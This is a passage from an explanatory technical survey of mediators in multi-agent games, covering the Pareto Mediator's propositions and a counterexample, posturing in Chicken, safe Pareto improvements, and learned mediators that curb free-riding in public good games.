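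McAleer and colleagues' first proposition is that, with two principals, delegating an action weakly dominates taking the same action oneself. The proof compares the two options for any action sᵢ. If the other principal does not delegate, there is at most one delegator, so the submitted actions stand and both options give the same payoff. If the other principal delegates, taking sᵢ directly still leaves the submitted actions in place and yields uᵢ(s), while delegating it brings the constraint into force and yields at least uᵢ(s).

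Delegating is strictly better for a principal only if the mediator sometimes finds an improvement for that principal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator never finds one for a principal who declares cooperation, so the C− and C+ rows are identical.

The result holds whatever a principal believes about the other. Unlike the Punishing Mediator, the Pareto Mediator guarantees that a principal who has worked out the best action to take alone can delegate that action and be no worse off.

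The proof works only for two principals. With three or more, the mediator may act for two of them whether or not a third delegates, and the third may then do better by not delegating.

### Full delegation can lower the total

The second proposition concerns pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomises. McAleer and colleagues claim that when both principals delegate in such an equilibrium, their total payoff is at least as high as in any pure equilibrium of the original game. This would be reassuring for principals who learn by repeatedly switching to their best reply. If they settle at all, they settle on a pure equilibrium, and judging by the first proposition, both will often be delegating there.

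The claim is false. A counterexample needs only two principals with three actions each.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |

The original game has two pure equilibria, (a, a) with a total payoff of 7 and (b, b) with a total of 10. The cell (c, c) has the highest total, but it is not an equilibrium because the second principal would switch to a and get 4.

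If both principals delegate, their declared actions lead to these payoffs:

| | Declare a | Declare b | Declare c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declare a** | 6, 1 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| **Declare b** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 20, 0 |
| **Declare c** | 5, 5 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |

If the declared actions would give both principals 0, every outcome meets the guarantee, so the mediator picks the one with the highest total, (20, 0). If they would give the first principal 0 and the second 4, the second must get at least 4, so the mediator picks (5, 5), which has the highest total of the remaining outcomes. If both declare a, no other outcome gives the first principal at least 6 and the second at least 1, so the mediator changes nothing.

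The principals are in equilibrium when both declare a. The first gets 6, and would get 5 by declaring something else and at most 6 by staying out. The second gets 1, and would get 0 by declaring something else and at most 1 by staying out. Their total is 7, 3 less than at (b, b).

It is also the only pure equilibrium in which both delegate. If both declare b, the first principal can gain by declaring a instead, because the declared payoffs then become 0 and 0 and the mediator gives that principal 20. The second principal's best reply is to declare a as well, which leaves them with 6 and 1. Two principals at (b, b) could therefore start delegating because it makes neither worse off, and then lower their total from 10 to 7 by following their own best replies.

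The proof has a gap in cases where only one principal keeps to the better original equilibrium. One such case in this game is the declared pair (a, b), with payoffs of 0 and 0. Both principals would do better at (b, b), so according to the proof the mediator must give each of them at least 5. But the mediator only has to improve on the declared actions, and it chooses payoffs of (20, 0). The second principal still gets 0, and so has no reason to switch from a to b.

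This example refutes only the comparison with the best original equilibrium, because (a, a) is also an equilibrium of the original game. McAleer and colleagues also make the weaker claim that no pure equilibrium of the mediated game has a lower total payoff than the worst pure equilibrium of the original, but the example with different payoffs refutes that too.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |
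| **b** | 7, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 8, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium of this game is (b, b), with a total payoff of 10. If both principals delegate and declare a, the mediator raises their payoffs from (6, 1) to (8, 1). Neither principal can get more by changing only their own choice, so this is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 9.

In an equilibrium where both principals delegate, neither can gain by leaving and playing its best reply to the other's declared action, so each still gets at least its minimax value. This guaranteed minimum is the same under a harsh threat and can be higher under a mild one.

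### Posturing in Chicken

In the first three-action game, the first principal gains by declaring *a* when the other declares *b*, although it would get nothing if they played those actions. Declaring an action for its effect on the mediator is a form of posturing.

The game of chicken, in which both drivers get 0 if they crash, shows the risk. The table gives a delegator's payoff for each declaration and each choice by the other driver.

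| | Other delegates, declares swerve | Other delegates, declares dare | Other stays out and swerves | Other stays out and dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declare swerve** | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Declare dare** | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

When both drivers delegate, each does best to declare "dare" whatever the other declares, so both declare it. The declared actions would give each driver 0, so the mediator can make both swerve, which gives each 6. This is better than the 5 they could expect from an adviser or the 4.67 from randomising on their own.

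But if one driver has not delegated, perhaps because a message never reached the mediator, both carry out the action they submitted and crash. Suppose a driver is sure the other will choose "dare" and thinks there is a probability q that the other has delegated. Declaring "dare" yields 6q on average and declaring "swerve" yields 2, so declaring "dare" is better whenever q is above 1/3. If both declare "dare" and each independently fails to delegate 10% of the time, they crash 19% of the time and get 4.86 on average. If each fails to delegate more than about 12% of the time, they would do better to randomise without a mediator.

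Posturing is dangerous when the best action to declare is one that neither principal would want both to carry out. The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem, because both principals would defect anyway.

In John Nash's 1953 model, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses, two players choose what they will do if they fail to agree, and a bargaining rule then picks an outcome that depends on those threats. Each player chooses its threat to improve its own final bargain, but a player can end up with less than it would get in a Nash equilibrium of the game without bargaining. The Pareto Mediator's delegators can influence the outcome in a similar way through their declared actions, because the payoffs from those actions determine which outcomes the mediator may choose.

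The impossibility results of voting theory limit what any rule can achieve when people may vote strategically. McAleer and colleagues remark that their design avoids these results because it has no notion of truthfully reporting preferences. A declared action makes no claim about preferences, so it cannot be a lie, but choosing what to declare is still a strategic problem. In Chicken, a driver's best declaration depends on how likely the other driver is to have delegated, and it may be an action that the declaring driver hopes never to carry out. The mediator also needs to know everyone's payoffs, and if the principals supply that information themselves, they are reporting preferences and could misreport them.

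### Improvements that do not reward posturing

Later research on safe Pareto improvements looks for ways to leave everyone at least as well off as under the default outcome, without first determining what that outcome would be. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider principals who each submit a program that can read the other's code. Each program has a default, which resembles a declared action, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. If both rules pick the same improvement on the default outcome, the programs carry it out, and otherwise they follow their defaults.

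A principal might refuse such an arrangement for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal prefers some program that renegotiates if two conditions hold. The principal must be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and it must choose to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal. The result resembles McAleer and colleagues' first proposition because in both, the fallback stays in place unless both sides agree to improve on it.

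How much a mediator improves on the declared actions affects how much principals gain by insisting on their own way. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, nobody gets anything. Suppose each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and their programs then move the meeting to the third. Each principal gets 1, the same as if it had given way. The Pareto Mediator would choose the first or second slot, because each is worth 4 in total and the third is worth only 2. One principal would then get 3 by insisting, compared with 1 by giving way, so the higher total also gives principals a stronger reason to insist.

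Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for improvements that leave the game's incentives unchanged. They point out that players in Chicken may claim to expect the equilibrium they prefer, whatever they believe, which makes it hard to agree on what would have happened otherwise. They propose a token game in which each player writes down a symbolic action, and the players commit in advance to the real actions and payments that each combination will trigger. Each player's payoff v in the original game becomes mv + b, where m is positive and both m and b may differ between players. This doesn't change how a player ranks outcomes or gambles over them, so a best reply in the original game is still a best reply in the token game.

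Their version of Chicken gives each player −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives it 0 and the first player 8, so it would never do this on its own. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so each player gets −2 in a crash instead of −9, and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player still gets 5, but the other now gets 3. When the first player dares alone, the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which produces the 5 and 3. The players produce the −2 payoffs by drawing lots between a real crash and both swerving.

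Both players are at least as well off in every case, and neither has a new reason to dare. The Pareto Mediator, by contrast, changes only the outcome in which both delegators declare "dare". It raises that payoff from 0 to 6, which makes daring the best reply to daring. As long as both drivers have delegated, they also do much better than they would in a softened crash.

Some games cannot be improved without changing the players' incentives. In the Chicken game with payoffs of 6, 7, 2 and 0, every outcome except the crash is efficient, meaning that no change can help one driver without hurting the other. The token game must therefore leave those payoffs as they are. If mv + b equals v for two different values of v, it equals v for every value, so the crash payoffs cannot change either.

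Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general test for two-player games in which the players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Once dominated actions are removed, an improvement of this kind exists if none of the remaining outcomes is efficient. One also exists if exactly one pair of payoffs is efficient, that pair gives at least one player their highest payoff in the remaining game, and that same player could also get a different payoff in it. If the players can sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the token outcome, improvements exist in essentially every game in which the total payoff can vary.

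### Simulations with learning agents

McAleer and colleagues argue that a mediator's performance while principals are still learning matters more than its equilibria. They tested the Pareto and Punishing Mediators in four simulated settings. In the first three, the learners mostly repeated whatever had brought the highest reward so far and tried random choices less often over time. Each learner chose both an action and whether to delegate.

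The first setting used random games, with each payoff drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The mediators searched all outcomes for the exact solution, which is possible only in small games, because ten players with ten actions each already have ten billion combinations. With two players and two actions, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator's total payoff. It performed steadily worse as the number of players or actions grew, and in games with many actions very few players delegated to it.

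In the matching game, every agent names a partner, and two agents get a reward only if they name each other. Rewards were random and could differ between partners. The Pareto Mediator paired up delegators who had no match, which could not hurt them because they would otherwise have got nothing. The Punishing Mediator broke up matches between delegators and agents who had not delegated. The Pareto Mediator produced much higher rewards than the Punishing Mediator or no mediator, and its advantage grew with the number of agents. Without a mediator, matches are hard to find in a large group. If ten agents name partners at random, each has a one in nine chance of being named by the partner it chose.

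### When the mediator misjudges preferences

The restaurant experiment also tested what happens when the mediator has the wrong payoffs. McAleer and colleagues used Yelp reviews of Massachusetts restaurants by people who had written at least five reviews. A recommender system predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The simulation had 300 restaurants with 1 to 10 places each.

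A diner's true value for a restaurant was the predicted rating plus α times a private value, which the researchers drew uniformly between 0 and 1. The mediator had only the predicted ratings. These matched the diners' true values exactly when α was 0, but the private part outweighed them when α was 2.

The Pareto Mediator could not check every combination of 300 restaurants, so it used a shortcut. It set aside the places that outsiders had booked and matched delegators to the rest, never assigning diners to a restaurant they were predicted to like less than the one they declared. This is stricter than the original constraint because it ignores crowding. Diners who declare an overbooked favourite have little chance of a table there, but the mediator still cannot offer them a place at a restaurant they would like slightly less. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate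 and suspect that a better one would improve the results.

The Pareto Mediator achieved a higher total than the Punishing Mediator or no mediator, whether or not it knew the diners' tastes. When it knew them, it came close to a central planner who assigned everyone. When it relied on faulty predictions of them, it did much better than the planner, who used the same predictions but often forced people into restaurants they did not want. Diners who could refuse the mediator's choices stopped delegating.

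Inaccurate predictions also undermine the guarantee, which holds only for the payoffs the mediator estimates. Suppose it predicts that a diner values restaurant A at 0.6 and restaurant B at 0.7, while the diner's private values are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With α at 2, A is actually worth 2.4 to the diner and B is worth 0.9. If the diner declares A and has a table there, the mediator may move the diner to B because it estimates that B is better, and the diner would lose 1.5.

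The freedom to leave protects this diner only after a bad meal, or if the diner already knows that the mediator predicts poorly. Over many rounds, learners can find out whether delegating suits them and, if it doesn't, go back to choosing for themselves. McAleer and colleagues call this graceful degradation. The freedom to leave gives much less protection to a principal who makes an important decision only once, or who cannot tell what the alternative would have been.

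### Cleanup

The last experiment used Cleanup, a simple video game in which two agents move around a grid containing an apple orchard and a river. Agents earn rewards by eating apples, but waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples. Cleaning the river helps both agents but puts the one that does it at a disadvantage. Agents can also fire a beam that reduces the other's reward. Each agent learned independently through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward.

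Each agent decided at the start of an episode whether to delegate all its later actions. If both delegated, the two mediators used the same joint strategy, which McAleer and colleagues had trained in advance to maximise the total reward. If only one delegated, the Pareto Mediator let both agents play their own strategies, while the Punishing Mediator used the delegator to reduce the other agent's reward as much as possible.

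Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards rose well above their levels in the original game. Agents never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. When one agent tried it, the other usually did not delegate, and both received low rewards. The average reward stayed close to its level in the original game, but the lower reward fell well below its own. Both mediators offered the same cooperation when both agents delegated, so the results show that the treatment of a lone delegator matters a great deal for reaching that cooperation.

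The Cleanup experiment is a weaker test of the guarantee because the Pareto Mediator did not check whether each agent would do at least as well as under its own strategy. It relied instead on the joint strategy being good enough for both agents.

All four experiments are small 2021 simulations without human participants. McAleer and colleagues measured rewards and the share of agents that delegated, but did not report which actions delegators declared, so the results do not show how often learners posture.

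### What has followed

Later researchers have trained mediators to respect participation constraints without using declared actions. Ivanov and colleagues trained one in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with an added action that lets the second principal sacrifice itself, receiving 0 while the first principal receives 5. A mediator trained only to maximise the total payoff learned to choose the sacrifice when both delegated, and the second principal delegated 0.2% of the time.

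The researchers then trained a mediator that also had to make delegating worthwhile for each principal. It chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both principals almost always delegated. The average total was 4.35, close to the maximum of 4.5 that the second principal would accept. If both principals declared defection to the Pareto Mediator, it would choose mutual cooperation for a total of 4, because it cannot offer a lottery. In Ivanov and colleagues' setup, principals decide only whether to delegate, so they cannot posture by declaring an action.

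McAleer and colleagues had suggested letting principals delegate during a game instead of only at the start. Ivanov and colleagues tested how long each decision should last in a two-step prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave the first principal −1 in the first step and 2 in the second, while mutual defection gave it 0 in both. When the principals could decide separately at each step, the first principal delegated in the first step only about 1% of the time. When one decision covered both steps, it delegated 99% of the time, because it expected to gain 1 overall. Committing for both steps meant accepting an initial loss and trusting the mediator to make up for it. Ivanov and colleagues also used small games and left larger environments to future research.

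*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned mediator for a narrower task. At each step, the mediator picks which agent moves first, with the aim of sharing rewards fairly. The agents then choose their own actions.

McAleer and colleagues also proposed an extension that allows payments between principals. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) explores a related approach in Cleanup, without a mediator that takes over the agents' actions. One agent can offer to pay another for each polluted square of river it cleans, and any agent can veto the contract. An agent that would refuse to do all the cleaning unpaid may agree to do it for a share of the gain.

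Experiments with language models have used simpler mediators. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the models design mediators that choose one action for all delegating players, based only on how many have delegated. Such a mediator could not send half the diners to each restaurant. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) let 18 language-model agents delegate individual trades in a simulated market, and mediation did best of the eight arrangements they compared. Their mediator can carry out a trade on the proposer's original terms, cancel it, or split the difference when the two sides propose different quantities. Splitting the difference would give traders a reason to exaggerate their demands, much as the Pareto Mediator gives drivers in Chicken a reason to declare "dare".

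## Free-riding on those who delegate

In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody can profit by not delegating, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. Ivanov and colleagues point out that this changes with three or more principals. The mediator can then have good reason to cooperate on behalf of two of them, and the third can benefit without contributing.

### A public good for three principals

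In a public good game, each of N principals has one unit and either contributes it to a common pool or keeps it. Every contributed unit becomes m units, and all the principals share the pool equally, including those who contributed nothing. Principal i's payoff is

rᵢ = (m/N) × (number of contributors) − cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if i contributes and 0 if it does not. Ivanov and colleagues use an example with three principals and a multiplier of 2, so each contributed unit returns 2/3 to every principal.

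| Number of contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Contributing lowers a principal's payoff by 1/3 whatever the others do. Without a mediator, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, although each would get 1 if all three contributed.

Suppose a mediator maximises the total payoff of its delegators. It keeps a lone delegator's unit, since contributing it would lose 1/3. It contributes for two delegators, because each then gets 1/3 instead of 0, and it contributes for all three if all three delegate. But full delegation is not stable, because a principal who leaves gets 4/3 instead of 1 while the mediator still contributes for the other two. Neither of those two would gain by leaving as well, since the mediator would then stop contributing and the second leaver would get 0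 instead of 1/3. One principal therefore stays outside, and the total payoff is 2 instead of 3.

The Pareto Mediator, which never leaves a delegator below its declared payoff, produces the same result. If two principals delegate and declare that they will keep their units, each is guaranteed at least 0, so the mediator contributes for both and raises their payoffs to 1/3 each. The outsider again gets 4/3, but would get only 1 by joining. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that with more than two players, staying out can weakly dominate delegating. It does not here, because a principal who joins a single delegator raises its own payoff from 0 to 1/3.

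A principal can also free-ride while delegating to the Pareto Mediator. If two delegators declare that they will contribute and the third declares that it will keep its unit, the third is guaranteed 4/3 and the mediator cannot change anything. The other two can prevent this by declaring that they will keep their units too.

A principal does better to stay out and let the others contribute if they are likely enough to delegate. Suppose each of the other two delegates independently with probability q. A principal who stays out gains 1/3 if both delegate and loses 1/3 if only one does, so staying out is better when q is above 2/3.

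### Why larger groups attract more free-riders

If k principals contribute, each of them gets mk/N − 1, which is positive only when k is greater than N/m. A mediator that maximises its delegators' total payoff therefore contributes for them only when there are more than N/m of them. If the group is larger than it needs to be, one delegator can leave and the mediator will still contribute for the rest, so the stable group is the smallest one above N/m.

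With ten principals and a multiplier of 2, the threshold is five and the stable group has six members. Each member gets 0.2, each of the four outsiders gets 1.2, and the total is 6 out of a possible 10. With 25 principals and a multiplier of 5, the stable group again has six members, and the total is 24% of what full cooperation would produce. With a multiplier of m, roughly 1/m of the principals join the stable group, so a smaller share contributes when contributions are more valuable.

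The free-riding problem disappears if the multiplier is low enough. The three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues give to language models has a multiplier of 1.5, so two contributors only break even. A mediator that contributes only when its delegators gain would therefore contribute only if all three delegated, and a principal who left would get nothing from the others.

Economists have found a similar pattern in models of environmental treaties and cartels. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, describe a consensus that stable coalitions in these models are small, except possibly when cooperation brings little benefit. They note that this consensus was based on examples with particular formulas, and re-examine it with a more general model.

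Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, show that a binding institution that covers only some of the players can form in equilibrium. In their laboratory experiment, players did form institutions, which increased cooperation and group welfare. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed successfully when they increased the group size from four people to eight or twelve.

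### Contributing less often when someone stays out

The mediator can remove the incentive to stay out by contributing with lower probability when not everyone delegates. In the game with three principals, suppose it contributes with probability p when two delegate and always contributes when all three do. A principal who stays out while the other two delegate then expects 4p/3, compared with 1 for joining, so joining is at least as good if p is at most 3/4.

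At p = 3/4, the third principal gets 1 by staying out and is indifferent between joining and not joining. Each of the two delegators then gets 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The third principal would leave if the mediator contributed more often, but if it contributed less often, the two delegators would lose more than necessary whenever the third principal stayed out. A designer who wants joining to be strictly better would choose a probability slightly below 3/4.

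The same calculation works for any number of principals. Each gets m − 1 if everyone joins. If one stays out and the mediator contributes for the other N − 1 with probability p, the outsider expects pm(N − 1)/N. Staying out does not pay if

p ≤ (m − 1)N / (m(N − 1))

When p is at this limit, each remaining delegator gets m − 1 − p.

| Principals | Multiplier | Highest p with one outsider | Each delegator's payoff at that p | Payoff if everyone joins |
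|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 4 |

As the group grows, the limit approaches 1 − 1/m. With a multiplier of m = 2, a very large group must give up about half of its contributions if a single principal stays out.

The limit on how often the mediator can contribute falls further when several principals don't delegate. For joining to be worthwhile at every group size in the game with ten principals, the mediator could contribute at most 56% of the time for nine delegators, 28% for eight, 12% for seven and 4% for six. Each figure depends on the one before it, because a principal who joins seven other delegators gets the mediator's contribution rate for eight.

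A simpler remedy is the mild threat, in which the mediator contributes only if everyone delegates. A principal who leaves then gets 0 instead of 1, which is a much stronger reason to stay, but those who have delegated get nothing if anyone is missing. Suppose again that each of the other two principals delegates with probability q. Delegating instead of staying out raises a principal's expected payoff by q² under the mild threat and by q(1 − q)/2 under the rule with p = 3/4. These gains are 0.81 and 0.045 if q is 0.9, but 0.01 and 0.045 if q is 0.1, so the rule with p = 3/4, which still rewards incomplete groups, is better at getting cooperation started.

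### Holding back and punishing

Ivanov and colleagues argue that a mediator that holds back contributions does not punish outsiders, because the delegators merely cooperate less often when the group is incomplete. The Punishing Mediator would contribute nothing for two delegators, leaving all three principals with 0. A mediator that holds back leaves the outsider with 1, compared with the 0 it would get without a mediator.

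Holding back is like punishment in that the delegators give up some of their own payoff to reduce the outsider's. Each delegator gets 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the outsider gets 1 instead of 4/3. But this mediator lowers the outsider's payoff only until the outsider no longer gains by staying out, whereas the Punishing Mediator keeps lowering it no matter how much the delegators lose.

In a public good game, a mediator that refuses to contribute can never push an outsider below the 0 it would get without a mediator. Outsiders have no such protection in other games. In Cleanup, for example, a mediator could make staying out unattractive by using the beam that reduces another agent's reward. Requiring that staying out be no better than delegating limits what outsiders can gain but sets no minimum for what they receive. To rule out harm to outsiders, a designer would have to add a minimum, such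 as the outsider's payoff in the original equilibrium.

### Training the mediator and the principals together

The designer derives the 3/4 rule from a known payoff formula. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a mediator that could find such a rule by trial and error, so they trained it alongside the agents that represent the principals. Each agent learns only from its own rewards and can delegate as one of its actions. The mediator's input includes which agents have delegated, and it can act differently for each group of delegators.

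Every learner consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. When an action does better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose it again. Let C be the set of delegators and Vᵢ(C) the total future reward that principal i can expect when exactly the principals in C have delegated. The naive mediator, as Ivanov and colleagues call it, maximises the sum of Vᵢ(C) over all i in C. In the public good game, this objective leads to the free-riding described above.

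Their constrained mediator has the same objective but must also meet two conditions:

- Joining pays: averaged over the groups that include i, Vᵢ(C) is at least as high as Vᵢ(C without i).
- Staying out does not pay: averaged over the groups that exclude i, Vᵢ(C with i) is at least as high as Vᵢ(C).

The conditions use averages because each principal decides before it knows who else will delegate. If principals decide independently in a one-step game, the two conditions make the same comparison between joining and staying out. The mediator can satisfy them by treating a delegator better or by leaving less for an outsider.

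Ivanov and colleagues use "incentive compatibility" for the condition that principals benefit from delegating. In most of mechanism design, the term refers to truthful reporting, but their principals report only whether they delegate, so the condition is a participation constraint. Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, distinguish willingness to take part, which they call "individual rationality", from reporting truthfully and following the mechanism's recommendations, which they call "incentive compatibility".

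The mediator handles the conditions with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights that act as a price for breaking a constraint. When it chooses an action for delegator i, it maximises

(sum of the delegators' rewards) + λᵢ × (i's reward) − (sum of μⱼ × j's reward over all outsiders j)

The weight λᵢ makes the mediator pay more attention to a delegator who would do better outside. The weight μⱼ makes it count an outsider's reward as a cost. After each round of training, a method called dual gradient descent adjusts the weights. For an outsider j, the update is

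log μⱼ ← log μⱼ − α[Vⱼ(C with j) − Vⱼ(C)]

where α is a small step size. If j does better by staying out, the expression in brackets is negative and the weight rises. If j would do better by joining, the weight falls. Updating the logarithm keeps the weight positive. The rule for λᵢ works in the same way.

In the public good game with two delegators and one outsider, this can lead the mediator to contribute with probability 3/4. Setting λ aside, one delegator's contribution raises the delegators' total by 1/3 and the outsider's reward by 2/3. The mediator therefore gains 1/3 − 2μ/3 from contributing, which is positive only if μ is below 1/2. Below 1/2, the mediator always contributes, so a player gains by staying out and μ rises. Above 1/2, the mediator never contributes, so a player gains nothing by staying out and μ falls. At 1/2 the mediator is indifferent, so it can contribute some of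 the time, and μ stays constant only if it does so 3/4 of the time.

Updating the weights requires an estimate of what a principal would have received if it had made the other choice about whether to delegate in the same situation. Nobody observes that reward, so the mediator's critic learns to predict the rewards of all principals, including outsiders, for any set of delegators. Ivanov and colleagues can then compare its predictions with and without a given principal in the set. The critic needs everyone's observations and rewards during training but not afterwards. Real principals might be unwilling to share that information, or might misreport it.

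### Results in the one-step game

Ivanov and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with groups of 3, 10 and 25 agents. The multiplier was 2 in the two smaller groups and 5 in the largest. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0, when nobody contributes, to 1, when everyone does. The percentages in brackets show how often agents delegated.

| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
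|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 (66%) | 0.891 (92%) |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 (16%) | 0.827 (96%) |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 (12%) | 0.817 (93%) |

With the naive mediator, the result for three agents is close to the predicted 2/3, with two agents delegating and one free-riding. The constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for two delegators, close to the theoretical 75%. Ivanov and colleagues found this precision surprising. They attribute it to the agents exploiting the mediator whenever it contributes too often, which pushes its contribution rate back down.

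Free-riding alone does not explain the naive mediator's failure in the larger groups. In theory, six delegators would form a stable group among either 10 or 25 agents, for a reward of 0.6 and 0.24 respectively. In practice, an average of only 1.6 of the 10 agents and 3 of the 25 delegated, too few to gain from contributing. An agent that delegated early in training would usually have had too few fellow delegators to gain anything, and so little reason to keep delegating.

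The constrained mediator contributes even when some agents don't delegate, which matters most in the largest group. If 25 agents each independently delegate 93.3% of the time, all of them delegate in only about 18% of rounds. A mediator that contributed only when everyone delegated would then achieve a reward of about 0.18, compared with the constrained mediator's 0.817.

These games are easier than most real conflicts because the agents are interchangeable. In the public good experiments, the mediator needed only the number of agents that had delegated, and it used the same policy for each of them. If 25 principals all differed, it would have to distinguish more than 33 million possible groups of delegators.

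In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran Ivanov and colleagues' code on a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The naive mediator came second among the methods they compared, while the constrained one settled on neither cooperation nor defection. They suspect that the constrained mediator's value estimates were inaccurate and that its constantly changing weights made learning unstable. The constraints are of little use in this game, because two principals cannot form an incomplete group for an outsider to exploit, but the result still shows that the training method can fail where a simpler one works.

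### How long delegation should last

In Ivanov and colleagues' games with many turns, each decision to delegate or stay out lasts for a commitment window of k turns. As in their two-step prisoner's dilemma, joining has to be worthwhile over the whole window, but not on every turn.

They tested this in a ten-turn public good game. Each agent starts with one unit and can contribute half of what it holds each turn. Agents keep their payoffs for later turns, so gains compound.

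| Agents and multiplier | Naive, k = 1 | Constrained, k = 1 | Naive, k = 10 | Constrained, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, multiplier 2 | 0.145 | 0.478 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| 10 agents, multiplier 5 | 0.000 | 0.729 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

When agents decided once whether to delegate for the whole game, the naive mediator did almost as well as the constrained one if there were three agents and just as well if there were ten. Ivanov and colleagues note that even the constrained mediator did not get all ten agents to delegate every time.

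Compounding explains much of the improvement. If three agents contribute in every turn, each agent's holdings grow by half per turn, from 1 to about 58 over ten turns. If two contribute and the third never does, the contributors end with about 4.7 each and the free-rider with about 15.7. The free-rider ends with more than the other two but much less than the 58 it could have had. When one decision covers all ten turns, an agent therefore does better to join, even if the mediator would contribute without it.

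When agents decide every turn, the benefit of joining is harder to learn. An agent that contributes 0.5 units gets only a third of a unit back from that contribution right away, and the rest of its benefit comes later, because the other agents then have more to contribute. Each agent saw only its own holdings and the turn number, so it could not see the others becoming richer. Ivanov and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the constrained mediator only partly solved the problem at k = 1. They had given each agent one fixed weight for all situations, and a mediator that must satisfy its constraints in every turn may be able to do less.

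A longer window would not stop free-riding if the turns were independent. In ten independent copies of the one-step game with three principals, a principal who stayed out of all ten would get 13.3, compared with 10 for joining. The naive mediator would still lose its third delegator, and only holding back or a stronger threat would help.

Longer commitments also allow principals to take turns. Zhu and colleagues use a game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No single round can benefit both players, so neither would agree to a plan that covered only the round of its own sacrifice. If they alternate, each gains 1 over every two rounds. The player who benefits first would do best to leave before its turn to sacrifice, so the agreement has to cover both rounds. In a 16-round version, the agents learned to alternate when they could commit to several rounds at once.

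The drawback of a long window is that a principal must keep delegating until it ends, even if delegation goes badly. Suppose the mediator has misjudged a principal's preferences, so the principal loses 0.5 per turn compared with acting alone. If it notices after the first turn, it loses 0.5 in total when k is 1 and 5 when k is 10. McAleer and colleagues' graceful degradation depends on the freedom to stop delegating, which a long window delays. A principal's circumstances may also change during the window, and an outsider that decides to join has to wait for the next window.

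*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models a population in which players first decide whether to accept a commitment and can still leave the game afterward. The option to leave made players much more willing to accept the commitment, but it did not lead them to cooperate, and many left the game instead. If principals can leave a mediator before they have to contribute, the number who sign up is therefore a poor measure of its success.

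### All-or-nothing agreements and larger settings

Zhu and colleagues avoid free-riding by allowing only agreements that include every agent. In each turn, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The agents carry out the plan if they all commit, and otherwise act independently. An agent that refuses therefore cannot profit from an agreement among the rest, just as under a mild threat.

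They tested this method in public good games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents and a multiplier of 1.5. When training also penalised proposals that harmed any agent, the agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time at every group size. These agents had learned together over many rounds. Detemple and Kosfeld's human groups of eight and twelve had far more trouble forming institutions, so this rate of agreement may not carry over to principals who haven't trained together. An all-or-nothing rule also lets a single stubborn or faulty principal block cooperation for everyone else.

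Guresti and colleagues tested learned mechanisms on somewhat larger groups. They used an adviser that recommends a complete plan of action to each agent, as a navigation app does. In one game, 15 or 30 drivers chose between two lanes, one with three times the delay of the other. Drivers entered in groups and could change lanes at two points. In each of two other games, ten agents chose routes through a small network.

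The mechanism learns separate plans for when everyone takes part and for when one agent opts out. Agents had less to gain by opting out than under ordinary reinforcement learning that maximised the group's total reward. In the lane and route games, the total reward was also often higher. Guresti and colleagues suggest this is because their method explores more options during training.

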